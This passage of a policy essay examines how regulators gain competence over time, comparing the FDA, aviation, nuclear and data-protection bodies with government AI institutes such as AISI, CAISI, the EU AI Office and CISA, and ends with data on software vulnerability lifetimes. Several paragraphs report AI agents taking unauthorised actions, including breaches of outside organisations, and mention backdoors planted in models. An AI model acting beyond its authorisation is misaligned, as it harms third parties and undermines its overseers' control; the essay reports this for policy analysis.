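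More worryingly, a second study by Carpenter's group, from 2012, found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later need serious safety warnings or leave the market. The agency could also meet a deadline without making a decision, by sending the company a letter listing the remaining problems. GAO found that the FDA approved 54 per cent of standard applications in the first round of review in 1998, but only 37 per cent in 2001.

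The rules also changed. Before the fee law, 49 per cent of new drugs qualified for a special status or faster route, compared with 74 per cent after 2012. Many of these routes don't require a drug to be better than existing treatments, and Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that standards of evidence have slipped as approvals have sped up. Part of the improvement in the table may therefore come from easier requirements. No equally good data series shows how long the FDA took to get better at telling safe drugs from dangerous ones.

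The FDA took much of the new capacity from its other work. Between 1992 and 2000, its drug review staff nearly doubled, gaining about 1,000 full-time equivalents, while everything else, including food safety and medical devices, lost about 1,200. The agency's total went from 9,013 to 8,917, so counting only drug reviewers would overstate the growth in its defensive capacity. The fee law required the FDA to keep up its own spending on drug review, and for eight years Congress didn't fund its staff's pay rises, so managers took the money from programmes that no law protected. As a result, the FDA inspected fewer makers of medical devices.

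The FDA also struggled to keep its new experts. The GAO reports that scientists in most of the occupations involved in drug review left the FDA at higher rates than those at other federal health agencies, and that heavy workloads led reviewers to skip training. Cuts can reduce staff far faster than attrition. According to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, the FDA eliminated about 3,500 positions in April 2025, more than one in six of its employees. It had taken the agency eight years to add a third as many reviewers. The paper also reports that the division that answers safety questions from doctors and the public lost at least three quarters of its staff.

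### Learning from crashes

Civil aviation is the hardest case for the idea that regulators improve simply with time. The US government began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents under a 1926 law, but many of the later improvements followed disasters. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later Congress created a new federal aviation agency with control over the country's airspace. An independent accident board followed in 1967. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a major fatal crash. Reaching that standard took about eighty years from the first law, and engineers and airlines deserve at least as much of the credit as regulators.

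The British Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what regulators learned from experience. It entered service in 1952, and in early 1954 two Comets broke up in flight over the Mediterranean. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of flight, until the cabin cracked from metal fatigue. A regulator that had kept the Comet on the ground would have saved the passengers, but might not have known to run that test.

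The investigators, however, learned from an existing aircraft and a test they could run without passengers, so they did not need a more advanced aircraft. Under the standstill test, aviation is a strong argument against stopping the *use* of a technology but a much weaker one against stopping its advance. Regulators have also found ways to learn without waiting for deaths. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them.

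A regulator can have the relevant case in its files and still not learn from it, as happened with nuclear power in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, taking over from an older body that had both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania knew about this event, and eighteen months later the same combination of valve failure and operator error partly melted the reactor there.

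After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it. The response was then quick. The regulator held up new operating licences for about a year while it rewrote its requirements, and within nine months of the accident the industry had set up its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons. The regulator had existed for four years and had a warning on file, and much of the technical knowledge had been available since 1977, but the changes became urgent only after the accident.

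### Data protection in Ireland

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison to AI because it is more recent and covers similar companies. It took effect in May 2018. Because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, Ireland's Data Protection Commission became their lead regulator across the EU. Its budget rose from about €12 million in 2018 to about €17 million in 2020, and its staff from roughly 110 to 145.

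The commission did not fine a large technology company under the new law until December 2020, 31 months after the law took effect, when it fined Twitter only €450,000. Its first very large penalty was €225 million against WhatsApp in September 2021, after 39 months. The commission had proposed at most €50 million, but the board of European regulators ordered it to raise the fine. In May 2023, five years after the law took effect, it fined Meta €1.2 billion.

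Fines show when an authority can carry a complicated case to the end against a well-funded opponent. They are a crude measure, since a regulator that persuades companies to obey might never need to impose one. Ireland needed more than three years to complete such a case, even with new legal powers, a growing budget and an office that had handled privacy complaints for decades. Most of that time went into working through the first cases.

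### Years or cases

None of these histories can cleanly separate years from cases, because a regulator accumulates both together. Economists who study factories have the same difficulty. They have known since the 1930s that the cost of making a product tends to fall as a power of the number already made. A simple way to allow for time as well is

*c* = *A* × *x*^(−*b*) × e^(−*gt*),

where *c* is the cost of one unit, *A* a constant, *x* the number made so far and *t* the date. The exponent *b* measures learning by doing, and *g* is the rate at which costs fall with time whatever the factory produces. In most industries output grows exponentially, so the logarithm of *x* rises almost in a straight line with *t*, and the data cannot show whether *b* or *g* deserves the credit.

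The Second World War broke this pattern. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) explain that military orders followed the needs of the battlefield, so production shot up, levelled off and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. The economists assembled 152 monthly series on labour productivity and cost data for more than 500 products. On average, experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

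This is some of the best evidence that organisations can improve with time separately from their own practice. But the time trend reflects improvements that reached a factory from outside, such as methods borrowed from other industries or better national institutions, and these depended on other people's work, which was especially intense during wartime. The balance between experience and time also varied greatly from product to product. Nobody has tested whether regulation behaves the same way. If it does, an agency with very few cases would still improve, at perhaps half the normal pace, as long as it could borrow from busy agencies.

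Some apparent learning may come from equipment. Lafond and colleagues cite work by the economist Peter Thompson on the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the war. Thompson found that much of the famous rise in productivity came from additional capital and that earlier researchers had overestimated learning by doing. For a young regulator, the equivalent of capital might be computers, testing software and legal powers to demand documents, which a government can provide without waiting for anyone to gain experience.

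### What a year without practice costs

If expertise comes partly from cases, it may also fade when the cases stop. Economists describe this with a stock of experience *K*, which each month keeps a fraction *λ* of its previous value and gains the new output *q*:

*K*ₜ = *λK*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ.

If *λ* equals 1, the organisation forgets nothing and *K* is its total past output. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge gained in production fades quickly, so total past output greatly overstates what an organisation still knows. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes the writer César Hidalgo, gives their estimate as a loss of 15 to 25 per cent a month. At that rate, a shipyard that stopped work for a year would keep between 3 and 14 per cent of its experience.

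Later work points to much slower forgetting. The same post attributes to Thompson a rate of 3 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave 48 to 69 per cent of the skill after a year. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) concludes that forgetting was far smaller than previously estimated and may have been zero. He used original records from the US National Archives to account for changes in the types of ship being built, which earlier researchers may have mistaken for lost skill. His data are richer, so the lower figures deserve more weight, but the range is too wide to support a precise forecast.

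Losing experience also harms performance less than these percentages suggest. If each doubling of experience cuts the work per case by 20 per cent, an agency that forgot half of what it knew would need 25 per cent more work per case. One that forgot 86 per cent would need about 87 per cent more, which would be a serious setback but would not mean starting from nothing.

Regulators may forget more slowly than shipyards because they keep written records, or faster because so much depends on the judgement of a few specialists. American nuclear licensing is a rare natural test. In February 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The commission was able to complete the review, though it took almost four years, because its staff had kept practising related skills by supervising about a hundred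 working reactors in the intervening decades. An AI regulator could stay in practice during a halt by continuing to test and inspect the models already in use.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI changes much faster than anything these agencies regulated. An approved drug remains the same molecule while it is on sale, and an airliner may fly for thirty years. The FDA's reform took four to nine years to have its full effect on speed. AISI's hardest cyber range was obsolete the first time the institute used it. An AI regulator may spend years learning to examine systems that companies have already replaced.

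How much this matters depends on whether experience with one generation of a product helps with the next. Studies of manufacturing have mixed results. Lafond and colleagues review research that found experience carried over between two generations of Lockheed airliners, but for only two of seven generations of memory chips. Skill in designing a test or questioning a company's evidence probably carries over from one AI model to the next better than knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses does. A halt would mainly help to preserve knowledge of particular models.

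Drug companies know their products better than the FDA does, but they must submit their trial results and get approval before selling a drug, which gives the agency knowledge that almost nobody else has. Without such a rule, an AI regulator sees what developers choose to show it, and the government bodies that now test frontier models vary in what they can demand. Even strong legal powers may not help if the regulator lets the company do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration had been regulating aircraft for sixty years when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, but it had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees.

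These examples probably make regulators look more capable than they usually are. Scholars study agencies that last and publish good records, and those that fail tend to disappear. Britain's Financial Services Authority had a large expert staff and wide powers, but the government abolished it in 2013, after it failed to foresee the financial crisis. A fair sample would include more agencies like it, and more that never received enough money to become competent. The maturation times for drug review and data protection are therefore a better guide to how quickly a well-supported regulator can become competent than to how quickly an average one will.

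How a government funds a regulator could matter a great deal during a halt. The FDA's fee income depends partly on how many applications companies submit. Between 1998 and 2002, companies submitted fewer than the agency had expected, and according to GAO it collected about $57 million less than planned while its reviewers' workload increased. It had to spend savings from earlier years to keep its staff. An AI regulator funded by fees for approving new frontier models would lose most of its income as soon as developers stopped building them, and might have to dismiss its experts just when they had time to catch up. Funding it from general taxation, or from annual fees on models already in use, would avoid this.

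## Staff, budgets and powers of government AI bodies

The government bodies that deal with frontier AI are funded mainly by general taxation rather than fees, so they depend on politicians staying interested. Four of them have enough of a record to compare: Britain's AISI; the small American centre for testing AI models, long known as CAISI; the European Union's AI Office; and CISA, the American agency that protects civilian government networks and helps to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack. Since governments began to take frontier AI seriously in 2023, AISI has grown, the AI Office has gained strong legal powers, and both American bodies have lost staff.

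### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI began as a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. The government made it a permanent institute that November and gave it its present name in February 2025. In May 2024 it reported having more than 30 technical researchers. Two years later it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Its technical staff roughly tripled in two years, whereas the FDA took eight years to nearly double its drug reviewers. This comparison makes AISI's growth look somewhat more impressive than it was, because it is much easier to find seventy specialists than a thousand.

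The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and can award more than £15 million in research grants. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says is for testing new systems, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms that the Chancellor included the money in his Budget a few days later. The money would raise the institute's annual budget by about 45 per cent if spread over four years, or by about 90 per cent if spread over two.

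AISI's leadership has been less settled than its budget. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025 and still held that role in June 2026. Its technical leaders, Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, were also still in their posts in June.

The institute cannot order a developer to do anything. It sees models before release because the major developers have agreed to show them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, argues that the institute still has influence because it feeds its findings to regulators and works with bodies such as the NCSC, and because Leung also advises the prime minister. Transformer offers one piece of evidence that the testing does some good. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities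 that AISI had found in the models. Developers can repair weaknesses they know about before release, but they might have found the same ones without AISI, and nobody has estimated how much harm the repairs prevented.

It is an open question in Britain whether voluntary access will remain enough. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute keeps the country in touch with American and Chinese developers but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

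### The American testing centre

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute within the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. It has since become CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The likely reason is an order President Trump signed in September 2026. According to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the order tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is still the more familiar name.

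The centre had three heads in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

On 8 November, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head. The story also ran in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* and on PBS News as *AP sources* (2026). Two former officials, who did not want to be named, told Burke that officials at the centre had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others told Burke that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence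 and perhaps more money.

CAISI has very little money now. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, but some accounts give $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, attributes the difference to a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Half of that loan brings the 2026 total to $15 million. AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's according to the Associated Press and almost six times according to Transformer, because they use different figures for CAISI. The loan ends with the 2026 fiscal year, so CAISI would have a third less to spend in 2027 if Congress repeated its appropriation.

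IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people even if CAISI spent nothing on computing. IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year, and one that could do everything the administration has asked of it needs $84 million. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. IFP favours a bigger centre, and it compared its staffing estimates with AISI's, so its figures show roughly what an American AISI would cost, but they don't measure how much the spending would improve safety.

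CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Developers often supply a version with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do. Edwards also reports new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Department of Commerce removed details of these agreements from its website the same month without explanation.

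In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In a letter dated 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's public work had exposed serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helping businesses avoid them.

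The centre still publishes advice on how to test models, so the Associated Press went too far when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. A list of announcements from NIST includes guidance from the centre, under its new name, on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* dates this guidance to mid-October and names two other agencies as co-authors. On 24 November the centre followed it with a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where *uplift* means the extra ability that people gain from using a model. The halt seems to apply to results for particular models. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that the testing itself continues. If so, the staff are still gaining experience,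 but outsiders can no longer learn from the tests or check them.

Expertise also does little good if decision-makers ignore it. In 2026 the US government restricted exports of Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved the release of GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. According to Transformer, the decision nevertheless resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and the test results had little influence. By then CAISI was two and a half years old and widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington.

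### CISA and secret testing

CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is far larger and works mostly on ordinary computer security. It had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year, after dismissals, early retirements and resignations. The number of people it lost that year was around ten times the size of AISI's entire technical staff. Its budget was nearly $3 billion in 2025. The White House asked Congress to cut almost $500 million and more than 1,000 positions from the agency for 2026, and hundreds of millions more for 2027.

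These losses came while the government was giving the agency more to do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to Budd's letter, the head of the NSA may decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. American capacity to test AI may therefore be growing inside the intelligence services while it stagnates at CAISI, but outsiders cannot tell because the process is secret. IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the model's release, although the agency's job is to defend the systems that such a model could attack.

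Turning a law into a working power can take years, even when AI plays no part in the delay. In March 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. The final rules were due in October 2025, but CISA missed the deadline.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in early 2024 to oversee the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it had about 125 staff, including engineers, lawyers and policy officials. Its legal powers are much stronger than those of AISI or CAISI. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can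 also order a supplier to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A supplier that breaks the rules, ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are unusual because they took effect on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone built a better model. The Act became law in August 2024, the duties on developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the power to enforce them began a year after that. The delay gave developers time to prepare and the office time to hire, but the powers are only useful if the office has enough people to exercise them. Ireland's data protection regulator, with a similar number of staff, needed more than three years to finish its first very large case.

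A fixed date can also be pushed back. The Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026 as well. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Writing standards takes experts and meetings rather than frontier AI, and two years was not enough time to finish them.

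### What the numbers measure

| Body | Money | Staff | Power over AI developers | Models tested | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical (2026) | None; developers agree to give access | More than 30 models (2026) | Test results, a report on trends in frontier AI, free testing software |
| CAISI (US) | $10m appropriation for 2026, or about $15m with the loan | Less than a third of AISI's (July 2026) | None; developers agree to give access | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | Results for particular models until June 2026; general guidance since then |
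| AI Office (EU) | Paid from the EU budget | About 125, not all technical (2025) | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (since August 2026) | No comparable count | Code of practice for general-purpose models (July 2025) |
| CISA (US) | Nearly $3bn (2025), mostly for work unrelated to AI | About 3,400 in January 2025, 2,400 by December | None | Shares in classified testing ordered in June 2026 | Joint guidance (October 2026) and a joint statement (December 2026) |

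Money and staff are inputs, and the number of models tested is a measure of activity. None of them measures how far the chance of a catastrophe has fallen. The table shows that the counts are a poor guide. CAISI reports more evaluations than AISI reports models, with less than a third of the staff, yet the developers' documents credit AISI with several discoveries and CAISI with none. This is partly because the units differ. Testers can evaluate one model several times, and a quick run of a standard benchmark and a month of expert attacks on one model could each count as one evaluation. CAISI may also have passed on its discoveries privately.

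Showing that a test reduced risk requires establishing that it uncovered a danger, that the developer or the government acted on the finding, and that they would not have done so otherwise. The public record sometimes covers the discovery, rarely the action, and never what would have happened without the test. Researchers studying the FDA had decades of review times and drug withdrawals to argue over. Government AI bodies are too new to have a similar record, and the catastrophes they are meant to prevent have not happened, whether or not such a body was in place.

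The staff figures support the conclusion that time alone has not made these bodies more capable. AISI grew because ministers kept funding it, and CISA shrank because the White House wanted a smaller agency.

### Which work could go on during a halt

IFP's costing for a fully equipped CAISI allots $24.6 million a year to building tests and standards, $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring AI, $10.2 million to sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing AI experts into government. Computing, contractors, managers and other overheads bring the total to as much as $84 million. Running tests and monitoring AI depends most on a supply of new models, and it makes up about a quarter of the cost of the four tasks. Under the standstill test, the other three tasks could continue with existing models.

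During a halt, AISI and CAISI would almost completely stop testing models before release, the work they are best known for. The testers could turn to older models that they had examined in a hurry, but they might find it harder to get access. Developers now cooperate partly because a government test is useful to them before a launch, and they would have no launches during a halt. A body that can demand access, as the AI Office can, would be less affected than one that relies on goodwill.

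IFP expects most tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI could hire engineers early to build them and later move them to other work. AISI's experience with the Zero Energy cyber range suggests that this expectation is much too optimistic while models are improving quickly. At present, much of the effort goes into replacing tests that have become too easy for models. In a halt, IFP's expectation would be closer to the truth, and the stock of useful tests would grow.

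A large backlog of problems also needs time more than new models. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in La Nación, points out that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave in the real world. Existing methods check the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes made along the way. Researchers could develop better methods using today's agents. IFP describes detecting *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and can trigger later, as an open research problem that many more people could usefully work on. A halt would let this research catch up, though the methods might need changes once development resumed.

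The slow pace of official guidance also suggests that these bodies would gain from a halt. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on handling AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. It published the findings on 2 November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). They mostly concern future work, such as updating NIST's general guide to responding to cyberattacks. Getting from the meeting to that list took nearly six months, about as long as the adaptation buffer for cyber. The centre's draft on uplift is open for comments for another three months and can't be finished until then. This kind of consultation doesn't require a stronger model, and cutting it short would make the guidance worse and less widely accepted.

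Legal powers pass the standstill test most easily. A legislature can give an agency the right to demand documents, or require companies to report incidents, whether or not AI advances. According to a TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach by one of its agents, and Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model. A reporting deadline could have shortened both delays. The co-founder sells security services, so he has an interest in stressing the gaps, but he has good grounds for complaining that the October guidance addresses the laboratories that train and test agents and has little for the outside organisations that the agents broke into.

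### Did incidents bring in the money?

If governments pay for defensive capacity only when AI frightens them, that capacity could stop growing during a halt, even though the work could continue. The British funding seems at first to fit this pattern. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, presents the £120 million in the context of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also mentions that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October, after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The Treasury announced its package two days later.

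Two days is too short for the PHP flaws to have led to a budget measure of this size. The summer's incidents could have led to it, but neither the Treasury nor AFP shows that they did, and the government had already been spending heavily on AISI for three years before any of these events. It would be hard, though, to explain another item in the same Budget without the summer's incidents: £40 million for a new unit whose stated purpose is to investigate and respond to incidents caused by rogue AI agents.

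In the United States, the effects appear slower and weaker. The White House drew up its request to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released, so neither model can have prompted it. Between July and October 2026, four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions, by TechRadar's count, and about half affected somebody outside the company. In November CAISI's budget was still $10 million a year, although OpenAI had by then joined those asking for an increase. Frightening events alone are therefore not enough to raise an agency's budget, at least within a few months.

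New capabilities can prompt officials to act even when no one has been harmed. On 2 December 2026, CISA, the NSA and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement after AI companies disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but wanted government and industry to upgrade their systems faster.

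Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that he expects Congress to do little for long periods and then act suddenly when "some scary thing happens". If he is right, a halt to frontier AI development would not immediately end new funding, because existing models would continue to cause incidents. The pressure on Congress would ease as defenders learned to prevent them. A body that had gained staff in a moment of alarm might then lose them, just as CISA lost a third of its staff in a single year.

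### Bills to make the capacity last

A law can protect an agency from some of this. CAISI exists only because the executive branch wants it to, and no statute defines its duties. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to change that. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needs. Transformer reports that House rules also barred the committee from authorising more than $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the centre may hire.

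The bill would give CAISI stability, but no power to make a developer hand over a model. Other proposals would impose requirements on developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would oblige developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day. A draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would oversee developers less directly, by requiring large ones to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, though they could ignore the auditor's advice.

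The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for such laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors and more reporting of safety incidents. A group of business leaders called for the government to have power to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

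Mandatory testing would need many more testers than CAISI has. If CAISI grew as fast as AISI did, it would take about two years to triple its staff. It would then have as many people as AISI has now, but a larger job. Funding is uncertain even if the bill passes. An authorisation sets a limit on spending, but Congress still has to vote the funds each year, so the $20 million could shrink in any year when AI seemed less alarming.

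## Long-run measurements of software security

Software is a promising place to look for protection that builds up with time and lasts, because a repaired program stays repaired until somebody changes it, whereas an agency can lose a third of its staff in a year, as CISA did. Researchers have followed some programs for many years, counting their *vulnerabilities* (mistakes in the code that an attacker can exploit) and working out how long each one was there before anyone fixed it.

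### Does old code get safer?

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed it from May 1998 to November 2005 and collected 140 flaws from the project's security page and four public databases. They dated the end of each flaw to its first public report or first repair, whichever came earlier. To date its beginning, they read through older versions of the code by hand to find the first one that contained it. When in doubt, they chose the earliest possible date.

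Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the version of May 1998. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In a statistical model fitted to the data, the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days at the start to 42 days at the end. But progress was slow. Half of the original flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, and the model implied that about a third of all the original flaws, or roughly 40, were still undiscovered after seven and a half years.

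OpenBSD as a whole improved much less than its original code. Developers fixed 73 flaws in the first seven release periods, 55 of them in the original code. In the last seven they fixed 60, only 29 of them in the original code. Fixes in newer code thus rose from 18 to 31. Some of the newer code provided security functions such as encryption, which attract more scrutiny, so the rise doesn't prove that programmers had become careless.

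Ozment and Schechter were responding to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at the same rate for years. Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a flaw first appeared, so Ozment and Schechter's dating is better. But they deliberately picked a project that takes unusual care over security, so their result may not hold for ordinary software. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

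A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter had no data on how many people searched OpenBSD or how skilled they were. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of fixes in Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, moved in proportion to the number of people making them. A count of known flaws therefore partly measures effort, and it leaves out undiscovered flaws.

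### How long a flaw survives

The number of people searching for flaws affects the age of flaws when developers fix them less than it affects the raw count. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated this age for 11 open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, starting from 5,914 flaws with a known repair. Because reading old versions by hand would have taken too long, they used developers' records of when each line of code last changed. They traced the lines in and around each repair back to earlier changes and averaged the dates of those changes, giving the most weight to the changes that came up most often.

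They checked this method on 1,171 flaws whose origin others had already identified. It overestimated the average age by 117 days. Estimates for single flaws were often wrong by two years or more, so the researchers used only averages over at least 20 flaws.

The average flaw had been in the code for 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. The average was 2.1 years for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 7.1 years for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. The ages closely followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw that has survived for five years is about as likely to be found next month as one that has survived for one year. About 2 per cent of the remaining flaws disappear each month, and half are gone after 2.9 years.

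This pattern explains why code that stops changing can become safer while a changing product does not. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a program, *g* the number that programmers add each year and *L* the average lifetime of a flaw in years. Then

d*N*/d*t* = *g* − *N*/*L*.

If nobody adds code, *g* is zero and the stock of flaws shrinks towards zero. If programmers keep adding flaws at a steady rate, the stock settles at *gL*. For example, if they add 100 flaws a year and each lasts 4.1 years on average, the program will contain about 410 flaws, and that total will stay the same even though the team fixes 100 a year. If safer methods then cut new flaws to 20 a year, the stock falls to about 180 after five years and 110 after ten.

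The long-run data are closer to the steady case. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of flaws at the time of repair rose by about 43 days a year. They think it more likely that developers add flaws at least as fast as they fix them, because the distribution of ages remained exponential. Its shape should have changed if developers were introducing fewer new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones. The researchers found some hope in Chromium, where the age of the code grew faster than the age of its flaws, perhaps because the oldest parts had few flaws left to find.

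### Memory-safe languages

If the stock of flaws depends on how many new ones programmers add, the surest way to shrink it is to add fewer. The most common serious flaws come from mistakes in handling memory. In C and C++, the programmer must make sure that a program stays within the memory set aside for it. If the programmer makes a mistake, an attacker may be able to overwrite other memory and take control. *Memory-safe* languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent nearly all such mistakes automatically.

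Google's Android team began moving new development to these languages around 2019 and left most of the old C and C++ code in place. Google (2022), Google (2024) and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) report how the flaws in Android's security bulletins changed afterwards. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | Other flaws (calculated) |
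|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | – | below 20% | – |

The number of memory-safety flaws halved about every two years, apart from a slight rise in 2023. Their share of all flaws fell partly because other kinds became more common, so the count is the better measure of progress. Memory-safety flaws were also more likely than others to be severe. In 2022 they made up 36 per cent of all flaws but 86 per cent of those in the highest severity category.

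The fall was faster than one might expect, given that most of Android's code was still in the unsafe languages in 2024. Google attributes this to the decay of old flaws. If flaws last *L* years on average, code that is *t* years old should have e^(*t*/*L*) times fewer flaws per line than new code. For five-year-old code, the factor is 3.4 with the 4.1-year average of Alexopoulos and colleagues, and 7.4 with the 2.5 years that Google observed in Android and Chromium. Most flaws are therefore in recent code, so making only new code safe removes most of them. In Google's simulation, the number of flaws falls sharply over a ten-year transition even though the amount of unsafe code is still growing.

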